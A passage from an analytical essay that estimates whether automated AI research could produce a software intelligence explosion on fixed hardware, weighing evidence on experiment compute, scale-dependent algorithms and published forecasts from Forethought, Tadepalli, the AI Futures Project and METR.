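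Byrnes checked this guess against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from engineering. Excluding hardware leaves a software improvement of about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is a guess, but the resulting rate matches the one Patel and Han found in small models, and neither result relies on larger training runs. Software progress at a fixed scale therefore seems real, though slower than most headline estimates.

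Much less is known about post-training. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning for reasoning works poorly below a certain scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes. But no one has measured how the efficiency gain changes with compute.

### What fixed compute would do to research

Past algorithms may have favored large training runs because researchers expected them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab with a long-term limit on compute, or an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware, might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. Some academic labs already do this.

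They also describe an extreme case in which this would not be possible. If T is training compute and A is the level of algorithms, capability is A × T as long as A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, better algorithms have no further effect, and capability stays at T² until someone trains a larger model. Under this assumption, software progress would stop even with unlimited research labor.

Forethought thinks each increase in scale may make a new set of algorithms useful. If so, progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which could make a software explosion less likely. But the past would also be a weaker guide to the future. An explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 operations might produce many improvements that don't work at 10^27, and nobody knows how large those improvements would be.

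Epoch AI's review concludes that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Automated researchers might find algorithms that scale better without larger runs, or accumulate many small gains that work at any scale. The reviewer thinks both are probably hard, because otherwise human researchers would already have done more of both.

### How much compute past discoveries took

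These experiments show how much an algorithm helps at different scales, but not how much compute researchers used to find it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) compiles records for 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, it adds up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it.

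Compute per innovation rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding nine innovations that used almost no compute. The speed of the hardware researchers used rose 2.1-fold a year. Performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But most of the innovations in that half date from before 2022. Of the 15 innovations from before 2022, 13 took less than 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly GPT-2's training compute, compared with eight of the 13 from 2022 and 2023 and none of the eight from 2024.

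Researchers may have run out of ideas they could test with little compute, or they may have made their experiments bigger simply because they had more chips. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek or Meta, which had enough hardware for large tests. Barnett expects researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation.

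The largest training runs grew even faster, by four- to fivefold a year according to Epoch AI. The compute behind a typical innovation therefore fell relative to the largest runs, which is some evidence that useful experiments don't have to grow as fast as those runs. The evidence is limited because Barnett counted only the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation. Later tests at full scale could have taken far more, and near-frontier experiments would be most useful for those tests.

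Barnett's list includes the two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total: the transformer, which took little compute to discover, and Chinchilla scaling, which took a lot. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla study used 1.05 × 10^23, about 2,600 times as much, because it had to compare many training runs of different sizes. Developers needed a lot of training compute to get most of the benefit of either change.

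Published papers also leave out failed experiments, so the total compute was higher than recorded, perhaps by a large factor. But researchers might have reached the same results with less compute. Barnett's records can't give a value for ε because they show how much compute went into successful research, but not how much less researchers would have discovered with a smaller budget.

The list also shows that some research labor hardly affects measured software progress. The nine innovations that took almost no compute were mostly ways to spread training over many chips or save memory. Researchers could check them without training a full model, though several still required very large clusters for a short time. Such work makes larger training runs possible, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations a model needs.

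A commenter on Byrnes's post gives figures that illustrate this. In 2019, the training system Megatron-LM ran a single chip at 30% of its peak speed. In 2024, Meta reached 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips. Engineers had to do a lot of work to keep so many chips busy, but outsiders would record nearly all of the result as growth in training compute. If hardware stopped growing, labs could move some of this labor to research that does raise A.

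### Whether small tests predict results in large models

A fully automated lab with fixed hardware could run many small experiments but few large ones. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a central question in the debate over a software explosion is therefore whether important algorithms carry over from small models to large ones.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithms into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scales. From published results, it estimates gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The estimated gains for rotary encoding and layer normalization, classed as compute-independent, were only about 1.7-fold each.

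They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows training efficiency with each change, relative to an unmodified model of the same size. Values below 1 mean the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Predicted type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
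| Rotary encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does the same calculation faster, while the last two changes reduce the work or memory needed to relate words to one another. As predicted, those two changes did better in the larger model, but neither became more efficient than the original design.

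The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubled in size, so an estimate based on the smaller model would have been about twice the real benefit. The decline probably doesn't continue at that rate, since Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use rotary encoding. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. They also didn't test the transformer or mixture of experts, which have the largest estimated gains.

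Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Their results support this but don't show how fast models would improve, because an algorithm that works equally well at every scale may still take hundreds of experiments to find.

Developers can reduce the risk that small tests will mislead them by using several model sizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models on which the developers test every proposed change to pre-training. They calculate how much extra compute the old method would need to match each result, and accept a change only if it reliably improves efficiency across the ladder. The smaller models must also reflect any data shortage the developers expect in the final run.

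This method suggests that experiments far smaller than the final run can be useful. But each idea needs several training runs, so even with unlimited AI labor, many ideas would still be waiting to be tested. A ladder can reveal an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale, but it may miss one that starts to help only above the largest size tested.

### Randomly assigned compute budgets

To address these gaps, Ho and Whitfill proposed measuring how much progress comes from data, testing whether algorithms from small training runs work in large ones, and randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how many innovations they produce. Random assignment would solve a problem with the historical record, which is that labs often buy more chips because they have promising ideas.

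Patel and Han have since tested the role of data in small models. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned compute budgets to human researchers. Such a trial would be expensive because important innovations are rare, so it would need many teams to detect a difference. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing whether innovations work at the frontier could require a frontier-sized training run, which few organizations can afford.

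Trials that use AI agents as researchers would be cheaper. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment in which an AI agent has a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. The agent can see how much of the budget each action uses, and the system stops its work when the budget runs out. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping everything else the same, which they need to do to measure the effect of compute.

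The closest results so far are correlations. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated attempts by AI coding agents at the same tasks. Among 312 runs, those that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, even when the agent and underlying model were the same (a correlation of 0.55). But the agents chose how much compute to use, and an agent may continue because its search is going well. The correlation fell to 0.12 among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, although a narrower range of compute use would weaken it anyway.

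More freedom in how to use compute can even make an agent's results worse. In one experiment in *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents tried to improve language model pre-training. Each agent normally had three full training runs of a 345-million-parameter model, but here it could divide the compute from the first two among tests of different sizes. Performance generally fell, and only GPT-5.4 improved. It used little of this compute, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse.

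Newer models may choose experiments better, but this result shows why a trial with AI agents could give a misleading ε. If an agent wastes its extra compute, compute will seem unimportant, even if a skilled researcher would benefit greatly from it. A useful trial would need agents about as capable as the automated researchers in the forecast. It would also have to vary both the amount of AI labor and the amount of compute, since ε depends on how their benefits compare.

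## From corrected returns to the odds of an explosion

Until someone runs such a trial, anyone who simulates a software intelligence explosion has to make an assumption about how much past progress depended on experiment compute. Most published models include compute in some form but rarely apply the full correction, and the odds they produce depend heavily on whether they do.

### Forethought's reductions

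Eth and Davidson based their first range for r, about 1 to 4, on the estimates for computer vision, chess and other fields, which run from 0.8 to 3.5. They also looked at algorithms in general, where the median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though they consider this figure especially unreliable. They then allowed for improvements the estimates miss. Post-training and faster thinking might double r, and new capabilities might double it again.

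To account for fixed hardware, they halve the range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They expect r to be lower if progress requires large experiments, and higher if methods that need little compute, such as better prompting, can achieve a lot. The correction formula also halves r if ε is 0.5 and labor and compute grew equally fast, or if ε is 0.40 at OpenAI's growth rates. The original range lies entirely at or above the threshold of 1, but if every value from 0.5 to 2 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the odds of acceleration are even.

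In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | starting point | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware is fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
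| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is needed because a lab can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a better model on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden treat this as equivalent to two doublings of the *number* of AI researchers, because small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

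Davidson and Houlden estimate the cut for hardware scale by comparing two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI found a doubling time of nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to algorithms that became useful only as hardware grew. For the last step, they assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits and that r falls by the same amount with each one, reaching zero at the limits. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then reduce r by 30%.

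They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of the median of 1.2, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. This gives a 58% chance that r is above 1, which they report as about 60%. With this range, halving the median lowers that chance by about 32 percentage points, so each adjustment matters.

### Is a cut from 4 to 3 large enough?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives labor and experiment compute equal weight (ε = 0.5). If the two inputs had grown at the same rate in the past, labor would have supplied half the growth in research effort, and holding experiment compute constant should cut r from 4 to 2. A cut to 3 implies an ε of only 0.25 under equal growth, or 0.18 if compute outpaced labor as much as it did at OpenAI.

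The next table is calculated from their inputs and is not a published result. The calculation changes only the cut for experiment compute, then applies their last two steps, treating the final one as a 30% reduction.

| Assumption about experiment compute | r after this cut | Final median | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 4.0 | 1.6 | 71% |
| Davidson and Houlden's cut | 3.0 | 1.2 | 58% |
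| ε of 0.5, equal growth of labor and compute | 2.0 | 0.8 | 39% |
| ε of 0.5, OpenAI's growth rates | 1.6 | 0.6 | 28% |
| ε of two thirds, OpenAI's growth rates | 1.0 | 0.4 | 7% |

So their own weighting, applied to equal growth, would lower the odds from about 60% to about 40%. The last two rows combine growth rates from a language model company with a return from computer vision. But the fourth row is plausible for vision too, since labor also accounted for about 40% of the growth in effort there if spending per author stayed constant.

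Davidson and Houlden reply that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. As labs got more chips, leading models also got bigger, so labs could not run more of these experiments than before. They add that experiments are much less of a bottleneck for post-training.

If only experiments of that size mattered, the relevant input never grew and no cut is needed. A value of 3 is halfway between no cut and the cut to 2, a reasonable compromise for someone unsure which view is right. I still expect a larger cut, because many discoveries came from experiments far below the frontier, and labs could run more of those every year. Barnett's records of 36 innovations fit this, since the compute behind a typical innovation grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The reply also works only if thinking is a good substitute for missing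 experiments.

The cut for hardware scale is at least as uncertain, and it may be too large. Epoch AI's nine-month estimate has a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes OpenAI's 16 months, so the difference between the two estimates may be noise. They also cover different years. Without this cut, the third row of the table would have a median of 1.4 and odds of 65%.

The odds also depend on when the simulation begins. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden start with today's AI and let its contribution grow gradually. They use a median r of 1.7, leaving out the reduction for worsening returns by 2030 because the simulation covers those years. The same calculation as before gives a 74% chance that r starts above 1, or 55% with the cut to 2.

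### Even odds without experiments

Tadepalli reaches a similar forecast with a different model, in which an explosion requires fast growth in both efficiency (research output per unit of compute) and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all).

Fast progress in capability or efficiency alone is not enough. If AI isn't capable enough, the tasks that humans still have to do slow down the rest. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a lab has to spread the same compute across more work. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

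The efficiency return of 1.07 given earlier comes from efficiency growth of 0.92 a year and staff growth of 0.86. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of how long a skilled human needs for tasks that AI can complete half the time. This task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Combined with data on how long research tasks take, this trend implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After attributing 46% of the trend to software, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

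Both returns were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56%, and the capability return in 85%. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and the results depended mostly on how fast efficiency grew. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli says that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too noisy and come from a period before AI did much of the research. The model also deliberately leaves out experiment compute. It describes when AI labor can replace human labor, and Tadepalli names experiments as one of the biggest possible bottlenecks that it ignores. (The 46% adjustment removes the effect of larger *training* runs, which is a separate problem.)

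Experiment compute affects one part of the simulation, the growth of research input, which Tadepalli lets vary from 0.64 to 1.15. The upper end is Ho and Whitfill's figure for staff and experiment compute together. But the lower end is the same distance below the central value on a logarithmic scale, so including compute this way widens the range without lowering the median. Even at the upper end, 0.92 divided by 1.15 gives a combined return of 0.80, not the labor return, which would be 0.27 with an ε of two thirds.

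In a rough calculation with Tadepalli's distributions, a full correction lowers the share of simulations that pass the efficiency test from 56% to about 36% if ε is 0.2, and to about 8% if ε is 0.5. This assumes that experiment compute grew only as fast as staff. The odds of an explosion can be no higher than these shares, because the capability return has to pass as well.

The same correction applies to the capability return, which has more room for error. It would still be about 1.7 with an ε of 0.5 and equal growth, but it would drop to about 0.86 with an ε of two thirds and compute growing as fast as it did at OpenAI. Both tests would then fail at Tadepalli's central values.

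### Models where compute matters differently

The AI Futures Project's model includes experiment compute directly, but an explosion in the model comes mainly from better research taste, which is skill in choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less once a lab is short of compute for experiments. But better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep speeding up progress when the number of experiments is fixed.

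The developers use the term "taste-only singularity" for when improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. This happens in 38% of their simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in their earlier AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time than the one before.

Compute affects this result less directly than in Forethought's model, because a low weight on labor does not itself weaken the benefit of taste. But if research effort includes experiment compute, it has grown faster than the number of researchers. The same software progress then implies that ideas became harder to find more quickly, so taste has to improve faster to keep up. The answer depends on how quickly AI gains taste, which the developers estimated from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills. That is weak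 evidence about research, and they describe many of their parameter values as intuitive guesses.

Compute also keeps growing in this model, so a simulation can reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity. Lifland's parameters give a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding. Lifland raises this to 30% to allow for factors outside the model.

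METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives compute much more weight. It combines labor and compute in Cobb-Douglas form, with labor's share between 0.12 and 0.35, so ε is between 0.65 and 0.88. That would be very pessimistic in a forecast with fixed hardware. Yet in most of the paper's simulations, AI software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035.

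Labor's share has little effect on when automation arrives in this model because labor and compute both grow quickly, and compute contributes more when labor contributes less. Automation adds labor, and the model assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The choice between Cobb-Douglas and slight complements also matters little because, with both inputs growing, the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

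With fixed compute and a fixed human staff, the same parameters would not produce an explosion. METR's ranges imply that doubling software would raise research output by at most 18% and make further improvements at least 23% harder to find, so progress would slow even in the most favorable simulation. The model was built to predict when AI will automate research, and METR warns that superhuman taste could make later progress faster than it predicts. Still, it shows how a forecast of very fast software progress can depend on compute that keeps growing.

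### The labor return under different assumptions

None of these models shows how its odds change across the plausible range of ε. The next table applies the correction formula to the OpenAI growth rates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which are 1.3 a year for experiment compute and 0.85 a year for labor. The ε = 0 column shows the uncorrected return.

| Software growth (gA) | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.43 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.67 | ε at which the return is 1 |
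|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (3-fold a year) | 1.29 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1.8 (6-fold a year) | 2.12 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 2.3 (10-fold a year) | 2.71 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Every uncorrected return is above the threshold of 1. With threefold software progress, even an ε of 0.2 brings the return below 1. With sixfold progress, the return is above 1 at an ε of 0.2, just below 1 at 0.43, and about 0.5 at 0.67. With tenfold progress, only the highest ε in the table gives a return below 1.

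The values of ε come from different kinds of evidence. The lowest is close to the exponent implied by the small Slack poll, 0.43 is Greenblatt's calculation from the AI 2027 figures, 0.5 is Forethought's weighting, and 0.67 comes from OpenAI's budget. Because the table measures labor by headcount, the converted values of 0.36 for the poll and 0.60 for Greenblatt's calculation are arguably better. With these values, the labor return at sixfold progress would be 1.14 for the poll and 0.64 for Greenblatt's calculation.

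Across these ranges, uncertainty about ε matters somewhat more than uncertainty about software progress. Moving ε from 0.2 to 0.67 cuts the return to about a third of its value, while moving from threefold to tenfold progress roughly doubles it. Tadepalli's finding that efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty may therefore partly result from leaving ε out.

### What better capabilities could add

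The table assumes that each doubling of software doubles AI labor. This understates the increase in labor if better software also makes each AI researcher more capable. In a more general model with fixed compute, each doubling of software produces b doublings of AI labor, so the labor return in the table has to be multiplied by b.

With threefold software progress, b would have to exceed 1.7 for the return to pass 1 at an ε of 0.43, 2.0 at 0.5, and 3.1 at 0.67. With sixfold progress, the threshold at 0.67 falls to 1.9. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 2 for b is therefore large enough to change the answer in several cases, but it is one of the hardest numbers to check. Human researchers do not become twice as capable when software improves, so the historical record contains no evidence about b. The AI Futures Project also thinks the quality of research taste is a much more natural unit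 for capability gains than the number of parallel workers.

The next table adds Forethought's other adjustments one at a time, starting from threefold software progress. This is again a calculation, not a forecast by Forethought.

| Adjustment, cumulative | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.43 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Capability gains (× 2) | 1.87 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
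| Post-training (× 1.45) | 2.72 | 1.74 | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| Fixed hardware scale (× 9/16) | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Worsening returns (30% lower) | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The two upward adjustments nearly triple the return, but the two downward ones remove most of that gain. Together, the four adjustments raise the return only about 14% above the simple corrected estimate. With the upward adjustments alone, the return is above 1 unless ε is high.

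Some of the adjustments may count the same thing twice. The threefold estimate is based on how well models predict text before post-training, so adding something for post-training makes sense. The sixfold estimate is based on benchmark scores of finished models, which already include some benefit from post-training, so multiplying by the full 1.45 would count that part again. Applying the cut for hardware scale to the sixfold estimate could make it too low, because it covers recent models, nearly all of which use transformers.

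Another risk is counting one gain in training efficiency twice, as both better AI researchers and more of them. A lab can choose the better use, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Davidson and Houlden interpret the Chinchilla results as implying that a fourfold gain in training efficiency lets a lab run equally capable models with between a quarter and half of the compute. Each doubling of training efficiency is therefore worth between half a doubling and one doubling in the number of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden value it at two doublings if the lab uses it for a more capable model instead.

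Davidson and Houlden checked whether r would still be above 1 without capability gains. To convert training efficiency into running efficiency, they lowered the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 1. They then raised it to between 1 and 2 to account for post-training and other ways to make models cheaper to run, and concluded that r above 1 was still fairly likely. But they left out all three downward adjustments in their main estimate, which would reduce the range to about 0.3–0.6, even with the smaller cut for experiment compute. Their case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much a more capable AI researcher is worth.

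### Fast progress with a return below 1

A labor return below 1 means that progress slows after full automation, but progress can still start fast because automation suddenly increases research labor. Davidson and Houlden use the same scenario as the AI 2027 interviews, with 30 AI copies of each researcher working 30 times as fast. With equal weights on labor and compute, the extra speed makes progress 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). With a λ of 0.6, the extra copies add only a factor of 2.8 (30^0.3). Together these make progress about 15 times as fast.

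A larger ε lowers this first jump as well as the labor return. The next table shows both effects for threefold software progress, calculated with Davidson and Houlden's formula for the jump and their λ. It leaves out the upward and downward adjustments in the previous table.

| ε | Labor return | First jump in speed | Each doubling takes | Software gain in the first year | Time until progress is back to its old speed |
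|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.60 | 22 times | 17% longer | about 5,300-fold | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 15 times | 22% longer | about 620-fold | 2.7 years |
| 0.67 | 0.32 | 6 times | 34% longer | about 31-fold | 1.5 years |

In a normal year, software would improve threefold. Davidson and Houlden estimate that compute and software growth together have recently been equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute each year. By that measure, a 31-fold gain is about a year and a half of overall AI progress, and a 620-fold gain is nearly three years. Even in the most pessimistic row, AI that can already do the work of human researchers would therefore produce more than a normal year's progress without new chips.

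These estimates could easily be too high. AI would probably speed up research before it could automate all of it, which would use up some of the easy improvements, so Davidson and Houlden use a median jump of 8 times instead of 15 in their simulations. The calculation also assumes that labor can replace compute as easily as Cobb-Douglas implies, even after a 900-fold increase in labor. If the two are complements, the first jump would be smaller and progress would slow down sooner.

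Davidson and Houlden's headline result depends on this jump as well as on r. They estimate a 57% chance that software improvements alone bring at least three years of overall AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance that they bring at least ten. Lowering r most directly reduces the chance of ten years of progress, because that much requires acceleration to continue for a long time. Three years of progress depends more on the first jump, and a large enough jump can provide much of it even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

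Hardware would probably not stay fixed in practice. If a lab kept adding chips after automation, experiment compute would grow again. The relevant figure would then move from the labor return towards the combined return, which is close to 1 in the OpenAI calculation.
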